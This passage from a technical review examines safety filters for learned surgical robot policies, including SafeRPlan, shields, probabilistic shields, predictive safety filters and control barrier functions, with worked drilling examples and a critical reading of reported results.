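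The comparison favours SafeRPlan, but it is limited because it took place in the simulator that Ao and colleagues built and tested registration from ultrasound. A scan taken on the operating table, as in Akre and colleagues' navigation group, gives registration much better images. A registration system might also close part of the gap by planning shorter paths, since SafeRPlan achieved its higher safe rate with some loss of depth.

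Whoever sets the caution factor λ chooses how much depth to give up. Ao and colleagues measured the safe rate and the depth for different values of λ and of a second filter setting, d, and averaged the results over the five people. A surgeon choosing a value would also need the individual results. In the preprint's tests on unfamiliar anatomy, for example, the filter reduced depth by about 12 mm in Jeduk and by more than 20 mm in Glenn.

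### Real scans, but a virtual drill

The last tests in the journal version used real ultrasound. One dataset came from a water model without soft tissue, so the researchers could not score harm to structures around the bone. Two others came from volunteers. The planner received real reconstructions of their vertebrae and moved a virtual drill through the anatomy from their scans.

The policies trained on the first group of volunteers, and the second group served only for testing. The average safe rates for three versions of the method were:

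| Version | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 92% | 71% |
| Filter and domain randomisation | 96% | 92% |
| Filter, domain randomisation and teacher-student training | 99% | 88% |

The full method performed best in the group it had trained on, but not in the new group. Domain randomisation clearly helped in the new group, raising the safe rate by 21 percentage points. Adding teacher-student training then lowered the rate by 4 points. That drop may be due to chance, because a 4-point difference between two equally good methods would not be unusual with 200 attempts each. But there is no sign that teacher-student training helps with new people, and the version that produced the headline results includes it.

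In the second group, about one plan in ten was unacceptable with either of the two better versions. Patients with poor images could do worse, because Ao and colleagues included only vertebrae whose surface the ultrasound had captured well enough. The rates of acceptable plans are lower than the preprint's 95.2% on unfamiliar anatomy, but the results can't be compared directly because the definition of safety was stricter and the images were real.

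An expert spine surgeon also rated the planned paths for each dataset. A surgeon can catch faults that the automatic test misses, such as an awkward entry through the muscle. However, only one surgeon rated the paths, so the results do not show whether others would have agreed.

### What the same group tried next

In *SonoGym* (Ao, Moghani and colleagues, 2025), the group tested a modified filter on a harder version of the task. The policy received simulated ultrasound volumes instead of a reconstructed surface. The drill had to follow a surgeon's planned path into the L4 vertebra, and anywhere in the body outside a narrow cylinder around that path counted as unsafe. The filter's network predicted the cost of the proposed move instead of the safe distance. If the predicted cost was too high, the drill stayed where it was.

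After training on five patients, the policy made 100 attempts on a sixth. The filter raised the share of safe steps from 88.3% to 89.8%, while the average depth error grew from 20.5 to 27.3 mm and the average sideways error from 5.7 to 8.9 mm. With the filter, 10.2% of steps were still unsafe, so if all attempts were equally long, at least 10% of them, and possibly all, contained an unsafe step.

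This filter removed only about an eighth of the unsafe steps. The two changes to its design may explain this. A yes-or-no cost doesn't rise gradually as the drill approaches the boundary, and a drill that freezes after a breach keeps adding unsafe steps, whereas withdrawing it would end them. The policy was also much less accurate than in the preprint, with a sideways error several times the clearance in a typical pedicle.

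Performance suffered less with new ultrasound images than with a new patient. When Ao and colleagues changed the network that generated the images, the filter raised the share of safe steps from 93.1% to 96.0%, with almost no change in depth error. They conclude that generalising across patients is still difficult, especially with few patient models. The results from the preprint and the volunteer tests are consistent with this.

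A month later, the group described a planner for spine drilling in *Robust-Sub-Gaussian Model Predictive Control for Safe Ultrasound-Image-Guided Robotic Spinal Surgery*. The paper notes that deep reinforcement learning often lacks safety guarantees, so the planner uses model predictive control instead. It uses explicit equations to plan several moves ahead, carries out the first move and then plans again, following a path from an earlier CT scan. At each step, it calculates a region that should contain the drill's true position with a probability of at least 99%, and it keeps this whole region within the safety limits.

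The researchers ran 100 simulated attempts that included breathing movements and drilling forces measured in pigs. With the new controller, the drill never broke through the front of the bone. With ordinary position control, which moves the drill towards the target at constant speed, the breakthrough rate was 6.47%. This cannot be a share of 100 attempts, so it is presumably a share of time steps. The new controller also kept every sideways breach below 2 mm, although only 34% of its results had no breach at all. With position control, 9% had none.

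The new controller also gave up depth for safety, stopping farther from the target than less cautious versions, which broke through in up to 4.39% of cases. The most cautious version assumed all errors could take their worst values and found no permissible way to reach the target.

This controller has a mathematical proof, but the proof assumes that image and motion errors stay within limits the researchers estimated from 100 attempts in the same simulator. If a real patient's ultrasound produces a larger error, the proof no longer applies.

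## How does a shield block unsafe actions, and what must it know?

A shield also depends on limits to what can go wrong in one step. It is a safety filter that developers compute beforehand from a model of the environment and a formal safety rule, and it permits only actions after which safety can still be maintained. While SafeRPlan's filter checks one estimated distance at a time, a shield specifies which actions are allowed in every situation in its model, based on what could happen several steps later.

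In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) adapted shields to policies that learn. Engineers had already proposed attaching shields to other control systems.

### The rule, the model and the game

Developers write the rule in temporal logic, which adds statements about time to ordinary logic. The operator G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". "The drill never enters the canal" becomes G(not in canal). A rule can also link consecutive steps. For example, G(withdraw → X not advance) forbids the drill from advancing immediately after a withdrawal. SafeRPlan's policy and filter can move the drill back and forth in a loop. A stricter rule that forbids any further advance in the same hole after a withdrawal would end this loop.

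Shields handle only rules that are broken at a definite moment. They cannot handle "the drill eventually reaches its target", because a drill that has not reached its target yet may still reach it.

The model, called an abstraction, has a finite number of states and leaves out whatever does not matter for the rule. It must include all the relevant behaviour of the real environment, because missing behaviour makes the shield unsafe. Including behaviour that never occurs in reality makes the shield stricter than necessary.

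A program then combines the rule and the model into a game between two players. The system player chooses the actions, and the environment player chooses the outcome of each action from those the model allows. The system player loses if the rule is ever broken. The environment player always chooses the worst outcome, so a winning strategy keeps to the rule whichever of the allowed outcomes occur. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the system player can ensure that the rule is never broken. The shield permits an action only if every possible outcome is in that region.

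Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. The valve lets in up to 2 litres per second when open and has to stay open for at least three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening it above 93 litres, because a tank at 94 litres could reach 100 before the valve may close. The game has 602 states, and the program computed a shield in less than a second.

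### A shield for one drilled hole

Suppose the far wall of the bone is at a depth of 10 mm, and a drill at that depth or deeper is unsafe. Depth is measured in whole millimetres. An advance is meant to cover 2 mm but may cover 1, 2 or 3 mm, and it leaves the drill moving. A moving drill can advance again or stop, but it may coast another 1 mm while stopping. A drill at rest can advance, stay still, or withdraw by 1 to 3 mm. A state is therefore the drill's depth and whether it is moving.

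The program computes the winning region backwards from the wall:

1. Every state at 10 mm or deeper is lost.
2. A moving drill at 9 mm is lost too. Advancing would take it through the wall, and stopping might let it coast to 10 mm. A drill at rest at 9 mm is not lost, because it can wait.
3. A moving drill at 8 mm can stop and will come to rest at 8 or 9 mm. This round adds no lost states, so the calculation ends.

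The winning region includes depths of up to 9 mm when the drill is at rest and up to 8 mm when it is moving. An advance can add 3 mm of depth, so the shield permits it only at depths of up to 5 mm.

| Depth | Permitted at rest | Permitted while moving |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 mm | advance, wait, withdraw | advance, stop |
| 6–8 mm | wait, withdraw | stop |
| 9 mm | wait, withdraw | nothing, but the shield prevents this state |

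A filter that checked only the next position would let the drill advance from 6 mm, because that step would take it no deeper than 9 mm. But the drill could then be at 9 mm and still moving, and no action would be certain to prevent a breach.

This protection can make the hole shallower. If a policy advances whenever the shield allows it, the final hole is 6 to 9 mm deep. If the drill could also advance by exactly 1 mm, the shield would allow this shorter step at depths of up to 7 mm, and the hole could always reach 8 or 9 mm.

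In SafeRPlan's simulator, the drill does not coast and can withdraw from any depth, so every state short of the wall would be in the winning region. The shield would need to look only one step ahead and would permit a 2 mm advance at up to 6 mm. This test is the same as requiring the safe distance to exceed the planned step plus the largest motion error, except that the shield uses a known distance instead of an estimate.

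### Offering safe actions or correcting the choice

A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. If it acts before, it gives the policy a list of safe actions. For a drill at rest at 6 mm, the list contains waiting and withdrawing. Without the shield, the policy might advance with a probability of 70%, wait with 20% and withdraw with 10%. Removing the option to advance and rescaling the other two probabilities gives 67% for waiting and 33% for withdrawing.

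A shield that acts after the policy replaces the chosen action only if it is unsafe. SafeRPlan's filter does this, with withdrawal as its fallback action. If the policy ranks its actions, the replacement can be closer to the policy's intended action. For example, if the policy ranks advancing first and waiting second, and only advancing is unsafe, the shield selects waiting. This kind of shield also works with an already trained policy that cannot take a list of safe actions as input.

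If a correcting shield is active during training, the developer has to decide what the policy learns from a blocked action. Alshiekh and colleagues describe either penalising the blocked action or crediting it with the reward its replacement earned. Either way, the finished policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on during use.

In tests on grid worlds, a simulated car, a submarine video game and the water tank, shielded learners never broke the rules and in most cases also learned faster. The car never crashed with a shield, but without one it was still crashing at the end of training.

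The guarantee covers every policy, however badly trained, as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. In the drilling example, if the patient coughs and pushes the bone 4 mm towards the drill in a single step, the guarantee no longer applies because the model doesn't include such a movement. The shield blocks only actions that could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model.

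### Limiting the probability of harm

The motion noise in SafeRPlan's simulator is unbounded, so a shield of the kind described so far would have to block every advance. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, notes that only probabilistic guarantees are possible when disturbances are unbounded.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) describes a shield that provides such a guarantee. The developer sets p, the highest acceptable probability that an attempt ever reaches an unsafe state. A program then calculates the lowest risk achievable from each state. Suppose a stopping drill coasts 1 mm half the time. A moving drill at 9 mm then has a minimum risk of 0.5, and every other state short of the wall has a minimum risk of zero. The standard algorithm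 approaches these values from below, and values that were too low would make the shield permit actions that are too risky, so the program uses a version that also computes an upper bound.

During an attempt, the shield keeps track of q, the risk the policy may still take. It starts at p. With each action, the policy also assigns a new q to every possible next state, subject to two conditions:

- The average of the new values, weighted by the probability of each next state, must not exceed the current q.
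- No new value may be below the minimum risk of its state.

Suppose the drill is at rest at 6 mm, q is 0.05, and an advance covers 3 mm in 10% of cases. In those cases the drill is still moving when it reaches 9 mm, where q must be at least 0.5. This uses up 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, the entire allowance. The shield permits the advance, but if the drill ends up at 7 or 8 mm, it cannot take any further risk. If q were only 0.02, the policy could choose this advance at most 40% of the time.

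The probability of reaching an unsafe state provably stays at or below p both during and after training, as the probability constraint described earlier requires.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks, mostly grid worlds, with between 81 and just over 100,000 states and values of p from 0.1% to 5%. PPO with the shield stayed within the limit throughout training and collected more reward than constrained policy optimisation and the Lagrangian version of PPO. But it learned much more slowly than ordinary PPO in two tasks where the shortest route was too risky.

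The method needs the probability of every transition that affects safety, which its designers acknowledge is a strong assumption. If 3 mm advances happened in 20% of cases instead of 10%, the advance from 6 mm would have a 10% risk, but the shield's estimate would still be 5%. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the model instead. The policy also has to assign the values of q, but a finished policy such as SafeRPlan's outputs only drill movements, so it would have to be retrained with the shield.

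A probabilistic shield that only corrects a finished policy cannot both guarantee the risk limit and leave every safe policy alone, as Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. Suppose half of all vertebrae are short and half are long, the limit is 5%, and a final advance of the drill has a 10% risk in either kind. A policy that makes this advance only in short vertebrae has an overall risk of 5% and is safe, as is one that makes it only in long vertebrae. A policy that makes it in both has a risk of 10%. While the drill is in a short vertebra, the shield cannot observe what the policy would do in a long one. Permitting the advance in both kinds therefore lets some policies exceed the limit, while blocking it in either kind interferes with a safe policy.

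An earlier type of probabilistic shield compares the risk of each action with the lowest risk available at that step. Heck and colleagues show that this does not guarantee a limit on overall risk, because several acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. They propose shields that start strict and permit more as they process records of past decisions. These shields do guarantee a limit on overall risk, but they can need very many records.

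### Searching for a safe continuation during the operation

A shield computed beforehand covers many situations that will never occur. A *predictive safety filter* instead computes during use, and only for the current state. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes one that searches at each step for a sequence of moves that obeys all limits and ends in a set of states already known to be safe. If such a sequence can begin with the move the policy proposed, the robot carries out that move. Otherwise it carries out the closest move that can begin one. The rest of the sequence is a backup plan, which the robot follows if the next search fails.

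In the drilling example, the known safe set could be every state in which the drill is at rest short of the wall. When the policy proposes an advance from 5 mm, the filter accepts it because the drill can advance and then stop, reaching at most 9 mm. The filter rejects an advance from 6 mm because the same sequence could reach 10 mm. The filter makes the same decisions as the shield without computing a table of all depths.

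Wabersich and Zeilinger's safety filter avoids the calculations that, in some methods for finding safe sets in advance, grow exponentially with the number of state variables. But the robot has to solve an optimisation problem before every move. Wabersich and Zeilinger demonstrated the filter on a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables.

The search also needs a model that predicts the effect of each move. In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026), Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues learn this model with an ensemble of five neural networks. SafeRPlan's five heads estimate a distance, whereas these networks predict the next state and the amount of random noise in it. The filter computes a certainty for each state and action:

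certainty = noise variance / (noise variance + variance between the networks' predictions).

If motion noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 mm and the networks' predictions have a spread of 0.1 mm, the certainty is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8. If the spread is 0.4 mm, the certainty falls to 0.2. The filter searches only for plans whose certainty stays above a threshold, which was between 0.7 and 0.9 in the tests.

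A certainty threshold would detect severe disagreement between the five networks, which SafeRPlan's filter can miss when their average estimate is high. It would still miss an error that all five share, and the proof assumes no such error exists wherever certainty is high.

The filter also computes reachable sets along the planned path and keeps them within the safety limits. Frauenknecht and colleagues checked these sets in 100,000 simulated runs of a cart balancing a pole, and the sets consistently contained the actual movements.

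For the training tests, they simplified the calculation, which they say breaks the formal guarantees. The new filter still had fewer violations during training than an earlier ensemble-based filter on all three tasks. Policies trained with it earned about as much reward as those trained without a filter. The table shows how often each filter failed to find an acceptable plan, and the new filter's average time per search in its fastest and slowest training runs.

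| Task | Failed searches, new filter | Failed searches, earlier filter | Time per search, new filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.04% | 0.56% | 0.04–0.1 s |
| Cart and pole | 0.75% | 7.15% | 0.3–1.7 s |
| Drone | 0.42% | 0.65% | 10–26 s |

When a search fails, the robot follows its last backup plan. If searches keep failing until that plan runs out, the simplified version carries out the policy's action without checking it. A surgical filter would instead need a fallback, such as stopping and alerting the surgeon.

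The drone has 12 state variables, and its search times are far too long for flight. A drill can pause between steps, but at 10 seconds per step, a 150-step attempt would need 25 minutes of computation for a single screw hole.

### What a shield would need in surgery

None of the tests by Alshiekh, Hamel-De le Court, Wabersich or Frauenknecht and their colleagues involved surgery. Pore and colleagues plan something close to a shield, a verifier that would run during the operation and block unsafe instrument moves. To build a shield for pedicle drilling, a developer would need a map of the anatomy divided into cells, a bound on motion error, and a reliable way to tell which cell the drill is in.

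The cells have to be small. A 7 mm drill in a 10 mm pedicle can shift sideways only within a 3 mm range without touching the edge. If the cells are 5 mm wide, as in SafeRPlan's images, none fits inside that range, so the shield could not certify any position in the pedicle as safe. With 1 mm cells, at least two would fit.

Small cells mean many states, especially when the drill can move in several dimensions. At a spacing of 1 mm, a 50 mm hole has 50 depths, but a cube with 100 mm sides has a million positions for the drill tip. With 40 values for each of the drill's two angles, there are 1.6 billion poses, 16,000 times the number of states in the largest test of the probabilistic shield. Storing one yes-or-no answer for each of SafeRPlan's eleven actions in every pose would take about 2 gigabytes, which is manageable. But halving the spacing in all five dimensions would multiply that by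 32, and the program would have to repeat the calculation for each patient.

The number of states becomes unmanageable when the anatomy can move or deform. If the vertebra can also shift along three axes and rotate about three, with ten possible values for each, there are a million times as many states. Soft tissue adds far more, since even 100 tracked points in the muscle, with three possible positions each, have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ arrangements for every pose of the drill.

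The developer can avoid most of this by leaving out of the safety model whatever does not affect safety. In one of the probabilistic shield's tests, a version of the game *Pac-Man*, the safety model included the player and the ghost but not the coins. For a drill that cannot move sideways in bone, the model could include only depth along the chosen axis. The shield would then be about as small as the one in the drilling example, but it would no longer cover the drill's movements through soft tissue or any skidding or bending in bone.

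Even this small shield needs the position of the far wall, which SafeRPlan's planner cannot observe. If the wall could be anywhere between 8 and 12 mm deep, the shield has to use 8 mm. It then permits an advance only at depths of up to 3 mm, so the hole ends at 4 to 7 mm. In a patient whose wall is at 12 mm, at least 5 mm of usable bone would be left undrilled.

Uncertain movement has a similar effect. If a single advance could cover 5 mm instead of 3 mm, the shield would also block advances from depths beyond 3 mm, even if the wall were known to be at 10 mm. With both uncertainties, it would permit an advance only from 0 or 1 mm. Krasowski warns that an imprecise safety rule may leave only trivially safe actions, such as a car standing still at an intersection; the equivalent for a drill is waiting outside the bone.

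## How does a control barrier function keep an instrument out of a forbidden region?

A control barrier function (CBF) uses a formula instead of the shield's map of cells, and it limits how fast an instrument may approach a forbidden region. The filter checks only the current command, whereas a predictive safety filter also searches for a safe continuation. A CBF filter needs a mathematical description of the forbidden region and a model of how the instrument responds to commands.

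### The barrier condition

Let x be the state, for example the position of a tool tip, and let h(x) be a smooth function that is positive in the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative in the no-go zone. The *safe set* contains every state with h(x) ≥ 0. For a tool tip near a blood vessel, h can be the distance to the vessel wall in millimetres.

A rule that h may never decrease would keep the tip out of the vessel, but it would also stop a tip 50 mm away from coming any closer. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace a better idea back to the mathematician Nagumo, who proved in the 1940s that h only has to stop decreasing at the boundary. The modern condition extends this to the whole safe set:

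dh/dt ≥ −αh

The barrier rate α is a positive constant. With α = 1 per second, the tip may approach the boundary at up to 50 mm/s when it is 50 mm away, at up to 2 mm/s when it is 2 mm away, and not at all when it is at the boundary.

To see why this keeps the tip in the safe set, multiply h by e^(αt). The product changes at a rate of e^(αt) × (dh/dt + αh), which the condition keeps at zero or above. The product therefore never falls below its starting value h(0), and so

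h(t) ≥ h(0) × e^(−αt).

The right-hand side shrinks but never reaches zero. With α = 1, a tip that starts 2 mm from the vessel is at least 0.74 mm away after one second and at least 0.013 mm away after five. No surgical robot is accurate to 0.013 mm, so a designer has to make the forbidden region larger than the vessel.

The condition also applies inside the no-go zone. There h is negative, so −αh is positive and h has to rise. If noise pushes the tip 1 mm into the zone, the tip has to start moving out at 1 mm/s or faster, and after three seconds it is at most 0.05 mm inside.

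The rate α determines where the tool starts to slow down. A tool approaching at 5 mm/s slows from a distance of 5/α mm, which is 25 mm for α = 0.2, 5 mm for α = 1 and 0.5 mm for α = 10. A low rate slows the tool even where it is in no danger, while a high rate leaves little margin for error. *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a version in which the filter adjusts this rate itself. The theory allows other increasing functions of h in place of αh, but *Grasp Execution Without a Planner* (2026) calls the linear form the standard choice for velocity-controlled robot arms.

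### Changing the command as little as possible

Suppose the policy proposes a velocity u_des and the tip moves exactly as commanded. Then h changes at the rate ∇h · u, where u is the velocity and the gradient ∇h points in the direction in which h rises fastest. The filter chooses the velocity that solves

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to ∇h · u ≥ −αh.

This is a *quadratic program*, an optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear constraints. For a single constraint, the solution follows from splitting u_des into a part along ∇h and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles has no effect on h, so the filter leaves it alone. If the part along ∇h breaks the condition, the filter raises it exactly to the limit, because any further change would take u farther from u_des than necessary. The result is

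- u = u_des, if ∇h · u_des ≥ −αh
- u = u_des + [(−αh − ∇h · u_des) / ‖∇h‖²] × ∇h, otherwise.

For example, an instrument tip is 2 mm from a flat no-go zone, with α = 1 per second. The policy commands 5 mm/s towards the zone and 3 mm/s parallel to it. If the first coordinate points away from the zone, then u_des = (−5, 3) and ∇h = (1, 0). This command would change the distance h at −5 mm/s, but the limit is −αh = −2 mm/s, so the filter adds (3, 0) and the command becomes (−2, 3). The tip approaches at 2 mm/s, and its sideways motion is unchanged.

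The model can also include motion that the robot does not control. If breathing pushes the tissue towards the tip at 1 mm/s, h falls by 1 mm/s even when the tip is still. At 2 mm the tip may then approach at only 1 mm/s, and below 1 mm it has to back away.

The filter needs one constraint for each no-go zone, and with several constraints, robots usually run a numerical solver at every step. In *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) derived a formula for any number of constraints. Once the program has identified which constraints limit the command, it can solve them directly as equations. Ten constraints have 1,024 possible combinations, so the program runs the solver only when the limiting combination changes and otherwise uses the formula. This could help with training, where thousands of simulations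 run in parallel and running the solver at every step would be slow. A designer can also merge several barriers into one, but Mestres and colleagues warn that this may shrink the safe set and doesn't ensure that a permissible command exists.

### What is lost when the robot holds each command

The proof above assumes that the robot updates its command continuously. A real robot holds each command for a short time T. The discrete-time condition is

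h(next step) ≥ (1 − αT) × h(now), with αT greater than 0 and at most 1.

With α = 1 per second and T = 0.1 s, a tip 2 mm from the zone must still be at least 1.8 mm away at the next step. If the robot instead held the 2 mm/s command from the example for 1.5 s, the tip would travel 3 mm and end up 1 mm inside the zone.

Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021) point out in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* that satisfying the continuous condition only at the moment of each command is not enough to ensure safety. Suppose a catheter tip is close to the wall of a round channel with a radius of 5 mm and moves at 20 mm/s along the tangent. The filter permits the command because the distance to the wall isn't changing at that instant. Even with short steps, the tip can go through the curved wall before the next command, as with the tangent moves in Safe Experience Reshaping.

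Breeden and colleagues restore safety by adding a margin of ½Tη to the required rate of change, where T is the length of a step and η is a bound on how quickly that rate can get worse during the step. In the channel, η is at least 20²/5 = 80 mm/s². With steps of 0.1 s, the margin is at least 4 mm/s, so a tip at the wall would have to move inwards at least that fast. With steps of 0.01 s, the margin is about 0.4 mm/s.

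The discrete-time condition has a different weakness, because it checks the position only at the end of each step. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) notes that such designs can permit violations between these checks. A tip that moves 4 mm per step could start 1 mm in front of a 2 mm vessel, pass through it, and finish 1 mm behind it. The condition would still be satisfied, because both the start and end positions are outside the vessel.

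### Limited and conflicting commands

A barrier h that measures only distance ignores how quickly the robot can brake. Suppose a tip is 2 mm from a no-go zone and moving straight toward it at 20 mm/s, and the robot can slow it by at most 50 mm/s². Stopping takes 20² / (2 × 50) = 4 mm, so a breach is unavoidable even though h is still 2. A better barrier subtracts the stopping distance from h, which gives −2 here and correctly marks the state as unsafe.

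This correction works only if the designer knows how hard the robot can brake. *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026) gives the example of a robot moving towards a keep-out zone at 0.8 m/s. The barrier function, calculated for braking at 2 m/s², is still positive, but the robot can brake at only 1 m/s², so it enters the zone even if it swerves.

*Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) uses a barrier to keep the instrument within an ellipsoid during each stitch, so that it cannot pull the needle far enough to tear tissue. The filter outputs velocities, so the guarantee holds only if the robot's velocity controller tracks them. Tracking error shrinks the region that the filter can certify as safe.

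Two barriers can also require incompatible movements. Suppose a tip is between two vessels, at distances d₁ and d₂, and the filter allows for 1 mm/s of unexpected movement towards either of them. The tip may then approach the first vessel at no more than αd₁ − 1 and the second at no more than αd₂ − 1. One velocity can satisfy both limits only if α(d₁ + d₂) is at least 2, so with α = 1 the gap must be at least 2 mm wide. In the middle of a 1.6 mm gap, the tip would have to move away from both vessels at once. The quadratic program then has no solution, and the robot needs a separate fallback action.

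A filter can also prevent the task from finishing while keeping the patient safe. If the target is directly behind a vessel, the policy keeps commanding the tip straight ahead. The filter removes most of the forward motion, and no sideways motion takes the tip around the vessel, so the tip slowly approaches the boundary and stays there. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* analyses such sticking points and proposes a modified program that eliminates some of them. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, still list infeasible programs and deadlock as open problems for barrier filters in reinforcement learning.

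### A barrier filter for learned surgical policies

A barrier filter for a real instrument needs a model that predicts how h will change. Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026) learn this model from data for their Safety-guaranteed Surgical Policy (*SSP*), a barrier filter that fits around an existing policy. They tested it in the SurRoL simulator and on the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of the widely used surgical robot.

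The model is a *neural ordinary differential equation*, a neural network that predicts how fast the state is changing instead of predicting the next state directly. The state is the position and orientation of the instrument's tip, and the command is its velocity. The network has the form

rate of change of the state = f(state) + g(state) × command.

Here f describes how the tip would drift without a command, and g describes how strongly it responds to one. The barrier condition is therefore still linear in the command, and the filter can still use a quadratic program. Hu and colleagues trained the model on 100 demonstrations per task, each 100 steps long. During training, they compared its predictions over ten steps with the recorded movement to expose small errors that build up over time.

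The learned model is never exact, so the filter subtracts the largest observed errors in the predicted rate of change and the predicted next state. To account for the second error, the condition has to hold for every state within that distance of the measured one. Suppose the tip's measured distance from a no-go zone is 2 mm and α is 1 per second, with errors of 0.5 mm/s and 0.2 mm. The true distance could be as small as 1.8 mm, so the filter permits an approach at 1 × 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3 mm/s. The permitted speed falls to zero at a measured distance of 0.7 mm.

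Hu and colleagues use two barriers. The spatial barrier surrounds the no-go zone. For a sphere, it is the squared distance from the instrument tip to the centre minus the squared radius. For a cylinder, it combines the tip's distance from the curved side with its distance from the flat ends, because the tip is outside the cylinder if it is beyond either the curved side or one of the ends.

The behavioural barrier keeps the instrument close to the demonstrations, where the learned model should be most accurate. It is 0.5² minus the squared distance to the nearest demonstrated state, so it allows distances up to 0.5. That limit may be too loose to restrict the instrument much. The distance mixes position with orientation, but if positions are in metres, as the test path lengths are, the tip could be almost half a metre from every demonstrated position, which is more than the 0.35 m length of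 the straight test path. A much tighter limit would interfere with avoiding a no-go zone that lies across the demonstrated route, because the instrument has to leave that route to get around the zone.

### Collisions and completed tasks

Hu and colleagues added the filter to three policies: one trained by reinforcement learning with demonstrations, one trained to imitate demonstrations, and a conventional controller that follows a given path. The tasks were to reach a needle, retrieve a piece of gauze, pick up a needle and transfer a block between pegs. Each figure in the table is an average over 60 attempts. A "safe success" is an attempt that completes the task without colliding with the no-go zone, and the arrows point from the result without the filter to the result with it.

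| Task and zone | Reinforcement learning: collisions (%) | Safe successes (%) | Imitation: collisions (%) | Safe successes (%) | Path follower: collisions (%) | Safe successes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach needle, cylinder | 50 → 0 | 50 → 100 | 58 → 12 | 42 → 50 | 92 → 17 | 8 → 27 |
| Retrieve gauze, cylinder | 72 → 0 | 12 → 68 | 75 → 18 | 13 → 20 | 98 → 0 | 2 → 98 |
| Pick up needle, cylinder | 98 → 0 | 0 → 87 | 100 → 5 | 0 → 12 | 100 → 0 | 0 → 88 |
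| Transfer block, cylinder | 57 → 0 | 32 → 65 | 100 → 10 | 0 → 65 | 68 → 8 | 12 → 20 |
| Reach needle, sphere | 70 → 0 | 30 → 100 | 82 → 7 | 18 → 45 | 92 → 0 | 8 → 100 |
| Retrieve gauze, sphere | 50 → 0 | 40 → 82 | 83 → 2 | 7 → 28 | 100 → 0 | 0 → 100 |
| Pick up needle, sphere | 98 → 0 | 0 → 62 | 97 → 2 | 3 → 12 | 100 → 0 | 0 → 87 |
| Transfer block, sphere | 58 → 0 | 27 → 55 | 100 → 0 | 0 → 97 | 47 → 0 | 17 → 22 |

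The filter cut the average collision rate across all 24 combinations from 81% to 3.4% and added only 1 to 4 milliseconds of computing time. It worked best with the reinforcement learning policy, which had no collisions in 480 filtered attempts. The 95% upper bound on that policy's average collision rate under these conditions is therefore about 0.6%.

The imitation policy did much worse. Counting attempts with collisions, it picked up the needle 99% of the time without the filter but only 12% of the time with it. Very few of the failures with the filter were collisions. The filter probably pushed the instrument into positions that the demonstrations did not cover, where the policy had not learned how to continue. Some attempts may also have ended in the kind of deadlock described above. The path follower had a similar problem when reaching for the needle past the cylinder, where at least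 56% of attempts ended with neither a collision nor a completed task.

The paper also gives a success rate that includes attempts with collisions, but for the filtered policies these figures repeat the results of the unfiltered ones, which leads to impossible combinations. For example, it reports that the filtered path follower picked up the needle in 78% of all attempts but did so without a collision in 88%, although the first figure should include the second. Only the rate of success without collisions can be used to judge how much the filter reduces performance.

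### "Guaranteed" and "near-zero"

The title claims guaranteed safety, but the abstract reports a "near-zero constraint violation rate". The filtered policies collided in 9 of the 24 combinations, and in the worst of them 18% of attempts included a collision. Hu and colleagues also cite positive safety margins as confirmation that the filter strictly enforces the boundary. But each margin is an average over many attempts, so it can be positive even when some attempts include a collision, as it was in the combination where 18% did.

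Their theorem states that a robot that starts in a safe state stays safe as long as the model's true errors never exceed the two error terms. The filter takes these terms from the largest errors observed while a policy was running, but future errors can be larger. After 100 independent runs, the next run has a 1 in 101 chance of producing a larger error than any of them, even if the task doesn't change.

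The filter changes the errors because it alters the route. For the two learned policies, the largest error in the rate of change was higher with the filter in 14 of 16 comparisons. In the block transfer past the sphere, it rose elevenfold for the imitation policy, from 0.0059 to 0.0657. Error terms taken from unfiltered runs could therefore be far too small for filtered ones. These figures combine position and orientation, so they can't be converted into millimetres of clearance.

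The proof relies on the behavioural barrier to keep the errors within their bounds. Staying near the demonstrations makes large errors less likely but does not rule them out. The argument is also partly circular, since the filter relies on the learned model to keep the instrument in the region where that model is reliable.

Sampling is another possible cause of the collisions. The theorem assumes continuous control, while the learned model works in steps of 0.1 s. If the robot holds each command for that long, any barrier rate above 10 per second makes the product of rate and step length greater than 1, so a permitted command can carry the tip across the boundary in a single step. Hu and colleagues tried rates from 5 to 25 on a straight path around a sphere. The average safety margin fell by about half as the rate rose, and they warn that high rates may break the constraint.

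In tests on the physical robot, virtual spheres and cylinders between the instrument and a needle or a piece of gauze served as forbidden zones. The reinforcement learning policy entered the zone in all 10 trials without the filter and in none of the 10 trials with it. Ten trials without a violation are still compatible with a violation rate of up to 26%. In another test, the path follower cut along a line on a model lung, left the line to avoid a spherical zone with a 90 mm radius, and returned to the line.

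The model and the policy transferred from simulation without changes, but the robot received the exact shape and position of each zone, and none of the zones moved. Hu and colleagues leave detecting no-go zones with a camera to future work.

### When the barrier is learned too

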